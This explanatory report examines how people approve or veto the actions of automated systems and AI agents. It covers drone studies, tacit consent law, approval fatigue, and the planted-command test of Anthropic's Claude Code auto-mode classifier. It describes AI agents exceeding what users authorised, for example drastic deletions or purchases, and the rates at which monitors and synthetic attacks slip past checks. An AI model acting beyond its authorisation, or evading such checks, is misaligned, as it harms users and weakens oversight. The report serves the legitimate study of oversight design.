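Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two rules. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some had a decision aid that was always correct, and others had one that was correct 95 per cent of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives.

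Three years later, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, reported a result that pointed the other way. They trained twelve people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. Three people used each of four displays:

- a table of arrival times and deadlines
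- a colour-coded timeline with the same information
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and recommendations for postponing particular targets
- the timeline with an exception rule, under which the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself after a countdown of up to 30 seconds, unless the operator vetoed it

Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one with seven changes of plan and a harder one with thirteen. In the harder session, the exception group scored significantly higher than the recommendation group (*p* = 0.032; if the displays were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time). It didn't score significantly higher than the groups with the table or the plain timeline. In the easier session, the four groups' scores didn't differ significantly.

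In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment, operators with the recommendation display armed and fired the weapons by hand, and the computer made recommendations only about the schedule. The display is therefore a poor match for management by consent, although Mitchell and colleagues treat it as the closest one and contrast their result with that of Ruff's team. They left out Sheridan's level 5, where the machine acts once the human approves, because they judged it similar to the exception display, so the experiment had no consent rule in the ordinary sense.

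The recommendation group also seems to have failed for a reason unrelated to permission. The warnings led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule, and they kept asking headquarters to postpone deadlines while other drones needed attention. A request made one minute before a deadline had about a one in eight chance of succeeding under the simulation's formula. Participants knew only that earlier requests were more likely to succeed, and many kept asking until the last moment.

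The experiment's summary also warns that the exception rule led to more attacks on friendly targets, but the data can't support this. Participants made only eight such errors in the whole experiment, seven of them in the harder sessions, and the displays didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.878). The operators who fired by hand from the plain table also made relatively many of these errors.

Mitchell and colleagues had expected operators under the exception rule to lose track of events, but observers rated these operators' grasp of the current situation higher than the other groups'. They were no quicker to answer side questions than the operators with the table, so keeping up took effort. Across all the displays, operators' failure to notice that a drone needed help accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Cummings and Mitchell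 (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated that even under management by exception, these lapses cut the number of drones one person could handle by 36 per cent, compared with a model that ignored waiting.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well consent works when experts give it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when time was short. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and above all when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback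 from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

The experiment shows that a trained person's approval can be a poor filter. In the calculation above, *k*(consent) may therefore be well below 1, which weakens the case for requiring approval. The experiment had no exception condition, so it can't show whether the pilots would have done better or worse with a veto. The next section covers why people approve things they should have refused.

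Time pressure harms decisions under any rule. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked people to redirect missiles in flight towards new targets while messages interrupted them. According to Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, participants could control up to 16 missiles before their performance fell. Under time pressure, they often sent an adequate missile instead of the best one available. The study varied the pace of work and not the approval rule, so it is better evidence about the danger of short decision windows than about consent or exception.

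Automation may not save the operator's time either. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants took longer to plan drone routes when automation was high, because they stopped to check an imperfect decision aid. In two others, people performed better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. Some errors arose because operators forgot which setting was in force.

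These experiments compared low and high automation, so applying their results to consent and exception rules is only an inference. It suggests a drawback to Miller's idea of giving each task its own degree of authority. If the file agent archives under an exception rule and deletes under a consent rule, a busy manager may confuse the two. She might ignore an archiving notice, thinking that the agent won't archive the files unless she approves.

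These studies don't settle which rule produces better answers, because Ruff's team and Mitchell's compared different things, and Mitchell's groups had three people each. All the participants were at their desks, waiting for something to happen. They failed to respond because they were overloaded or had missed a cue, never because they were ill or asleep. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how well people answer, but very little about what happens when nobody is there, which is when the two rules differ most.

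### When is silence consent?

In the calculation, silence is a gap to fill in the least burdensome way. An exception rule often comes with the stronger claim that someone who had the chance to object and didn't has agreed. Philosophers call this tacit consent and have argued about it mainly in connection with the state. John Locke held that people who live in a country tacitly consent to obey its government.

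A. John Simmons challenged that view in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), but he accepted that silence can sometimes be real consent. In his example, a company chairman announces a new time for the next board meeting and asks for objections, and the directors agree by saying nothing. Simmons identified five conditions under which silence counts as consent. They apply equally well to a veto window, as in the two versions of the file agent that announce deletions and proceed unless the manager objects.

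| Condition for silence to count as consent | Three working days, with the full list | Sixty seconds, with no list |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that her consent is in question | Only if she has seen the notice | Only if she is at the screen |
| There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and she knows how to object | Met | The period is definite but far too short |
| She can tell when the period ends | Met, if the notice gives the hour | Met by the countdown |
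| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met, if one click is enough | Met, if she is at the screen |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for her | Depends on the firm | Depends on the firm |

A longer window helps with the second condition but can't guarantee the first. If the manager is in hospital, she doesn't consent to anything, however long the notice runs. Reminders and a second recipient make it more likely that someone sees the notice. A read receipt is some evidence that someone did, though they may have opened the message without understanding it.

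The last condition depends on how the firm treats people who object. Suppose each veto leaves the drive too full for anyone to save their work, and the director asks the manager why she is holding everyone up. She may then stay silent about a deletion she thinks is wrong. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) distinguishes control over an outcome from authorisation by the people it affects. A lack of resistance shows little about authorisation, because people may suffer for objecting or have no way out. For the same reason, a low veto rate does not by itself show that everyone trusts the agent.

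Farzulla's own standard is much stricter than Simmons's. He proposes that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, with each person's standing weighted by their stake in the outcome. Taken literally, this requires unanimous agreement from everyone with a stake in the old files, so one designer on long leave could block every deletion. Farzulla allows majority thresholds but regards them as departures from the principle. Few firms could run a shared drive on unanimity, but his standard does show a problem with relying on the manager's silence. Even if it counts as her consent, it doesn't obviously count as the consent of a colleague whose folder is on the list.

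An exception rule, which lets an agent act unless someone objects, can be legitimate even if silence doesn't count as a decision. Suppose a manager agreed in January that the agent may delete old video after three days' notice if she doesn't object. That agreement authorises a deletion in June, and her silence in June merely leaves the authority in place, so the firm doesn't need to pretend that she made a new decision. But the agreement covers only what she agreed to. If the agent starts deleting contracts under the same procedure, the firm again has only her silence as authorisation.

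### Silence in contract law and data protection

Contract law generally refuses to treat silence as acceptance. In the classic English case, *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew didn't reply, and an auctioneer later sold the horse by mistake. The court held that the uncle had no contract, because he couldn't oblige his nephew to answer. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, silence or inactivity likewise "does not in itself amount to acceptance".

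The exceptions resemble Simmons's conditions. In American law, silence can bind someone who accepts the benefit of a service, knows that the provider expects payment, and has a fair chance to refuse. It can also bind people whose past dealings make it reasonable to expect them to say so if they don't want the goods.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about consent to the use of personal data. It requires a statement or a "clear affirmative action", and its preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. In the *Planet49* case (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box on a lottery website was not valid consent to cookies. Yet the GDPR also contains something close to an exception rule. An organisation may process some data on the basis of its legitimate interests, without getting consent or treating silence as consent. People then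 have a right to object, and if they object to direct marketing, the organisation must stop using their data for it.

Even an explicit yes may not bind the user when software gives it. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that European law treats an agent's click as an expression of someone else's will. The click binds the user only within the authority the user gave, unless the other party could reasonably rely on the appearance of authority. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to 100 euros and it announces a purchase for 150. On this reasoning, if the user didn't object within an hour, that silence wouldn't normally extend the agent's authority unless the original arrangement provided for it.

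A public authority's silence often counts as approval. If the European Commission misses its deadline for deciding on a merger, EU law considers the merger approved. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people may generally begin thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. The EU's Services Directive makes tacit approval the general rule for licences to provide services, although countries may make exceptions for reasons such as public safety.

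These procedures are largely consistent with contract law. The merger authority knows about the application and its deadline, and has staff whose job is to respond, whereas the nephew had no duty to reply to his uncle. Deemed approval also protects the applicant from indefinite delay by placing the risk of silence on the authority, which is best able to avoid it. By the same reasoning, a firm could more easily defend an exception rule if the notices went to a staffed desk with a duty to read them than if they went to an ordinary employee's inbox.

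### Proceed, hold or move to a safe state

If nobody answers, a system waits under the consent rule and proceeds under the exception rule. It can also move to a safe state, which means doing something less harmful than either the proposed action or continued waiting. For example, the file agent could move the old files to cheap offline storage, which frees the space and still lets the firm get the files back.

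Suppose that retrieving files from offline storage costs an average of 5 per proposal. With the earlier figures and a bad deletion costing 10,000, each unanswered proposal costs 49.5 if the system holds and 100 if it proceeds, so archiving the files offline is far better than either. Even if a bad deletion costs only 1,000, proceeding costs 10, twice as much as archiving. The hard part is finding a safe state like this one. An email can't be partly sent, and an agent that has promised a client an answer by noon may have no harmless option after noon.

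A moving car can't hold while it waits for an answer, because it is still travelling. UN Regulation No 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver's constant supervision. When such a system nears the limit of what it can handle, it prompts the driver to take over and continues driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt, though a severe fault can trigger it earlier. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, usually in its lane. Braking is meant to be no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

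The default here changes after about ten seconds, from proceeding to moving to a safe state. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the amended Regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and at least another 160 while braking. The safe state is safer than driving on with nobody in control, but a stationary car on a motorway is still dangerous. The later section on delay and interruption covers how long such periods should last.

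Software agents usually have an easier choice, because most of their work can wait. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for programmers who build agents on its platform, uses the example of an expense claim. The software can wait up to seven days for approval, sending a reminder after four hours and referring the claim to a manager after twenty-four. In the guide's timeout example, the software reports that nobody answered and stops with an error, so the claim remains unpaid.

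That outcome depends on a few lines of code that check whether an approval arrived. The guide's basic example omits them and goes straight from waiting to processing the claim. What happens after seven days then depends on whether the waiting function raises its own error or returns nothing. If it returns nothing, the software pays the claim without anyone's approval. A programmer could accidentally turn a consent rule into an exception rule this way, and nobody would find out until a request went unanswered.

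Cloudflare suggests referring an unanswered request to someone else, such as a manager. The manager may be away too, so the system still needs a default for when the last person in the chain doesn't respond.

The Soviet nuclear command system known as Perimeter is an extreme example of authority that shifts when nobody answers. Its workings remain uncertain, and public knowledge of it comes largely from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers. In the most common account, leaders would activate the system during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch a retaliatory strike would pass to a small crew in a bunker, who could still refuse. Other accounts describe a system that could launch without any crew, so the leadership's silence and the sensor readings would together be enough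 to start the launch.

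## Do people who are asked to confirm really check?

A consent rule protects the design firm's files only if the office manager looks at the list before she says yes. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied had to approve the automation's actions, and they still let through many they should have stopped. People may do worse with software agents. In one large experiment in 2026, they refused only about one in seven clearly dangerous requests.

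### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must answer many similar requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Both lead people to approve requests carelessly, but for different reasons.

If the manager reads the first ten deletion requests of the day closely and barely reads the sixtieth, the cause is fatigue, and she may trust the agent no more than she did in the morning. Automation bias can affect even the first request, when she is rested and has time, because she assumes that a program that has scanned the whole drive knows better than she does which files are old. Sending her fewer requests should help with fatigue, but it does little about automation bias and could make it worse, since people tend to check a machine less after it has been reliable for a long time.

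Much of the early evidence on careless approval comes from web browsers and other consumer software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog for more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily when it resembled a software licence agreement, which years of installing programs had taught them to click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed about 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox and found that design strongly affected how users responded. Users clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings.

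Hospitals had the same trouble with prescribing software. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found in a review that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so the high override rate partly reflected good judgement. Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined fatigue more directly. They found that the more reminders clinicians received, the less likely they were to accept one, especially when the software repeated reminders about the same patient.

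In a classic study of automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave experienced pilots in a simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the same pilots had insisted in interviews that they wouldn't do so on such an alert alone. Repetition can't explain this mistake, which human factors researchers call an error of commission because the person follows a wrong prompt. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A manager who must approve each deletion risks mainly errors of commission. If the agent deletes by itself and reports only the cases it flags as doubtful, she risks errors of omission as well.

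### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before most of these actions. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check, called auto mode, would replace most of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they believed was a coding study.

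The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then put the same commands through the automated check.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 (89 per cent). The rest of the table can be worked out by subtraction, using Anthropic's figures for the cases where the two disagreed.

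| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the commands that the automated check let through would have helped very little in this experiment. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, about 5 per cent, so using both checks would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

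Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias may be part of the reason. Some testers may also not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a computer that wasn't theirs.

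The decline may partly reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the command's position at random, and a tester who reads every prompt slowly may never reach the fiftieth. The late group may therefore contain more people who clicked quickly from the start.

Because each tester had only one command, we also cannot tell whether a seventh of them check everything or all of them check about a seventh of the time. In the first case, a firm could find the careful people and give them the job. In the second, two independent reviewers would together catch about 25 per cent, and it would take about fifteen to match the automated check.

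The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, but these testers had no code of their own at risk, and a programmer has a much better reason to read a command that would wipe her own database. The commands were "clearly dangerous", so the experiment doesn't measure how well the testers or the automated check catch subtle harm. The announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that either of them refused, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

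Anthropic sells the product, designed the comparison and benefits when customers let Claude run for longer. It also offers some evidence from real work, drawn from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing quite different work.

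In a blog post that shares the announcement's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the commands through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment with the planted command.

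### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. They may well be, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish it, because the company says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users who checked would approve too.

A manager's approval rate is a poor measure of whether she checks requests. If one in a hundred of the file agent's requests is bad, a manager who makes no mistakes approves 99 per cent of them, and one who approves them all unread has a rate of 100 per cent. Now suppose that two managers each receive 100 requests, three of them bad, and each approves 97. One may have refused the three bad requests, while the other approved those and refused three harmless ones because she was in a hurry.

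The most important measure is the share of bad requests that a person refuses, which the last section called *k*. Estimating it requires knowing which requests were bad. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms test their reviewers with wrong but harmless proposals, and block these proposals before they take effect. Firms would also record how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy grants it.

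Users reject plans much more often than commands, turning down 39 per cent of those Claude presents for approval. This may be because people read plans and ignore commands, since a plan arrives less often and is in ordinary language. But a plan is also easier to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Someone may reject a plan because they want something else, whereas a user who has left the choice of commands to Claude has no such preference and can object only to a command that looks wrong.

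Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of impatience. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds automatic approval of everything in 80 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear, a problem discussed in the next section.

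A user who always clicks yes may not trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned from such approvals to stop asking would wrongly treat them as the user's preference.

### What other researchers have found

Two smaller experiments give a less bleak picture of human checking. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, twelve each, with half of the requests unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests, and so refused 45 per cent. (Volunteers who saw more of the background approved fewer.)

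Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action refused 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones.

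| Who decided | Bad requests among those they saw | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | One, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| 34 non-programmers deciding on every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The people, the tasks and the meaning of "bad" all differ, so the table can't isolate a single cause, but the rarity of bad requests is an obvious candidate. Someone who has just refused two requests will look harder at the next one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in visual search. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when they appeared in half of the trials and 30 per cent when they appeared in one trial in a hundred. Most of a real agent's requests are harmless, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in this respect than the other two.

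Yan's experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that fewer prompts lead to better checking. In a second group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. These participants refused 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, slightly less than those who answered all 18 prompts. A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. People who have written the rules may feel that they have already dealt with the matter.

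A test with eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes is too short to show much about fatigue. An action also counted as "excessive" just because the task hadn't called for it. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and most of them were probably glad of the help.

The best available data on how checking changes over months come from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from each person's first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more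 lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. The fall in comments fits both explanations, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Their stronger argument is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Even so, the reviewers declined to approve most of what they reviewed.

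Many developers who review a coding agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the others), even after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much they used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers were reporting their own habits, so if anything they are likely to have overstated how carefully they check.

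Some people do check and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects. Some ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem. Participants' confidence barely varied between tasks, though their success in finding defects varied a lot. More effort would not necessarily have helped those who missed the defects, because they were checking the wrong things.

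### When a program gives the approval

Auto mode still requires approval but lets a program give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, go ahead without any check. For most others, a separate model looks at the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, and judges whether the user authorised it. The model doesn't see the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them.

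If the check blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides. If Claude Code is running without a screen and nobody is available to ask, it stops. The default when nobody responds is therefore not to act, but only a small minority of actions reach that point.

Authority moves from the user to whoever writes the criteria. Anthropic wrote most of them, including the instructions for interpreting a user's intentions. Users can list the places they trust and add prohibitions and exceptions. A user who keeps the default settings accepts the company's view of what counts as dangerous, much as the manager in the first section accepted someone else's threshold for a full drive.

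When auto mode first appeared in March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. It missed nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated a general request from the user as consent to a particular, drastic step.

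The difference between this 17 per cent and the testers' 86 per cent does not measure the benefit of automation, because the 52 actions include some that employees had themselves caught and refused. Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

The file agent's figures from the last section show that whether a manager should check deletions depends on what could replace her. If one proposed deletion in a hundred is bad and each bad one loses the firm 10,000, unchecked deletions cost an average of 100 per proposal. A manager who catches 13.6 per cent of the bad ones saves 13.6. A program that catches 83 per cent saves 83, minus about 0.2 for the good deletions it blocks. If the manager really does catch nine out of ten, she saves 90 and the firm should keep her,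 provided the extra 7 or so is worth her time. The rates come from a different kind of work, so this is only an illustration.

Anthropic strengthened the check before August by adding a category of actions that it is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and by giving it more information about where data would end up. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks and found that it missed 12 per cent before the changes and 7 per cent after. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

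On 22 October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The announcement notes that the company's published evidence is specific to Claude Code, so it doesn't show whether the check is as good at judging an email or a purchase. Software is a favourable place to start, because programmers can undo many mistakes with version control, and a command is more explicit than a favour to a friend. In Yan's simulated day, the model passed every excessive action to a person, who then approved nearly half of them.

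### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Giving up on prompts needn't mean giving up on supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how habits differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of them. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

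Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, experienced users have switched from a consent rule to an exception rule with an interrupt. Part of the increase in interruptions is nearly inevitable, since users who no longer see prompts have to object in some other way. People who like working this way may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

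The interruptions show that these users are paying attention, though usually not to danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey, where developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) and only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption also has to come in time, and a single deletion is instant. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

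### Review times in insurance and military targeting

Outside software, reviewers are rarely tested with planted errors, and the evidence is usually how long a review took. In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors didn't open the files.

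Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so denied nobody care. In this response, Cigna didn't dispute the speed of the reviews. It in effect claimed that these cases didn't need a doctor's individual judgement, and if so, the signature added very little.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

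The Israeli army denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. No outsider has been able to check either account against the army's records, and the officers' testimony about the 20 seconds is weaker evidence than Cigna's internal figures. If the officers are right, they had time to recognise a man's voice but not to examine why the system had marked him, whereas the army's account implies that analysts had already examined this before the final 20-second check.

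## What does the operator know when the decision arrives?

Even a careful operator with plenty of time can approve a mistake if the request leaves out what she needs to know. Suppose the file agent asks the office manager to approve this line:

`find /Shared -type f -atime +730 -delete`

The shell command specifies exactly which files to delete, namely every file in the shared folder that nobody has opened for two years, according to the drive's records. A manager who can't read shell commands learns nothing from it, and one who can still doesn't know how many files it will delete or whose they are.

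### Seven parts of a request

For an approval, information completeness has at least seven parts. Each one lets the manager judge something different.

| Part | What the file agent could tell her | What she can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact act | The names of the 4,000 files, and that it will delete them, not archive them | Whether the signed contracts are among them |
| The reason | Friday's backup needs 30 GB | Whether anyone needs the space |
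| The evidence | Each file's date of last use, and the source of that date | Whether the files are really unused |
| The alternatives dropped | Moving the files to offline storage | Whether something less harmful would do |
| The consequences and their reversibility | The storage provider keeps no copies | How carefully to check everything else |
| The system's uncertainty | It couldn't classify 200 of the files | Which files deserve her time |
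| The time left | It will ask again on Monday if she doesn't answer | Whether she can consult a colleague first |

The evidence can mislead the manager even if the agent reports it accurately. Some drives don't record when people read a file, so a price list that the whole office consults every day may look as if nobody has opened it in years. If the manager knows the dates come from the drive's access records, she can ask the IT contractor whether those records are reliable.

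A single figure for uncertainty doesn't help the operator much. If the agent assigns 98 per cent confidence to its choice for each of 4,000 files, and that figure is accurate, about 80 of the choices will be wrong. The operator can't tell which ones from a list where every file has the same score.

Missing alternatives are the omission a manager is least likely to notice, because a request to delete looks the same whether or not the agent considered archiving. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority even if managers give final approval. Park tested models on 20 business decisions with two options each, and compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor fits a model to values the vendor has chosen. The aligned version was much less able to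 change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. A vendor may therefore have narrowed the options before the manager asks anything. The evidence for commercial models is less direct, because Park had no versions from before alignment training to compare them with.

All seven parts assume that the operator knows the system can act. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX didn't know this about one piece of its flight-control software.

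### Holding the right to decide without deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of what happens when the person with the right to decide knows too little to use that right. A principal can choose one of several projects, or none, and a subordinate, called the agent, can recommend one. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that neither person would choose without investigating.

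The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. The principal picks her own favourite project if she is informed. If only the subordinate is informed, she follows his recommendation, because his favourite is still better for her, on average, than doing nothing. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

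If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, and the two investigate independently, there are four possible cases:

| | Subordinate informed | Subordinate uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Principal informed | Principal decides: 24% | Principal decides: 6% |
| Principal uninformed | Subordinate decides: 56% | No project: 14% |

The principal has the right to decide every case but uses her own judgement in only 30 per cent of them. The subordinate decides 56 per cent.

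Her formal authority still has some value. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.56 × 60, or 63.6. If she gives it to him, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and takes her suggestion when only she is, so she can expect 0.8 × 60 + 0.06 × 100, or 54. The whole difference of 9.6 comes from the 24 per cent of cases in which both are informed.

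### Control against initiative

The principal could try to remedy this by investigating more, but that would discourage the subordinate. His work affects the decision only if she is uninformed, since otherwise she ignores his recommendation. In the model, his benefit from extra effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, the probability that she is uninformed.

If the principal doubles *E* to 0.6, that return falls from 0.7 to 0.4 of its value if she never investigated. Suppose the subordinate's chance of being informed falls in proportion, from 0.8 to about 0.46. He then decides in only 18 per cent of cases, so she has much more control. But her expected payoff rises only to about 71, before subtracting anything for her extra work. It would have reached 79.2 if he had kept working as hard as before.

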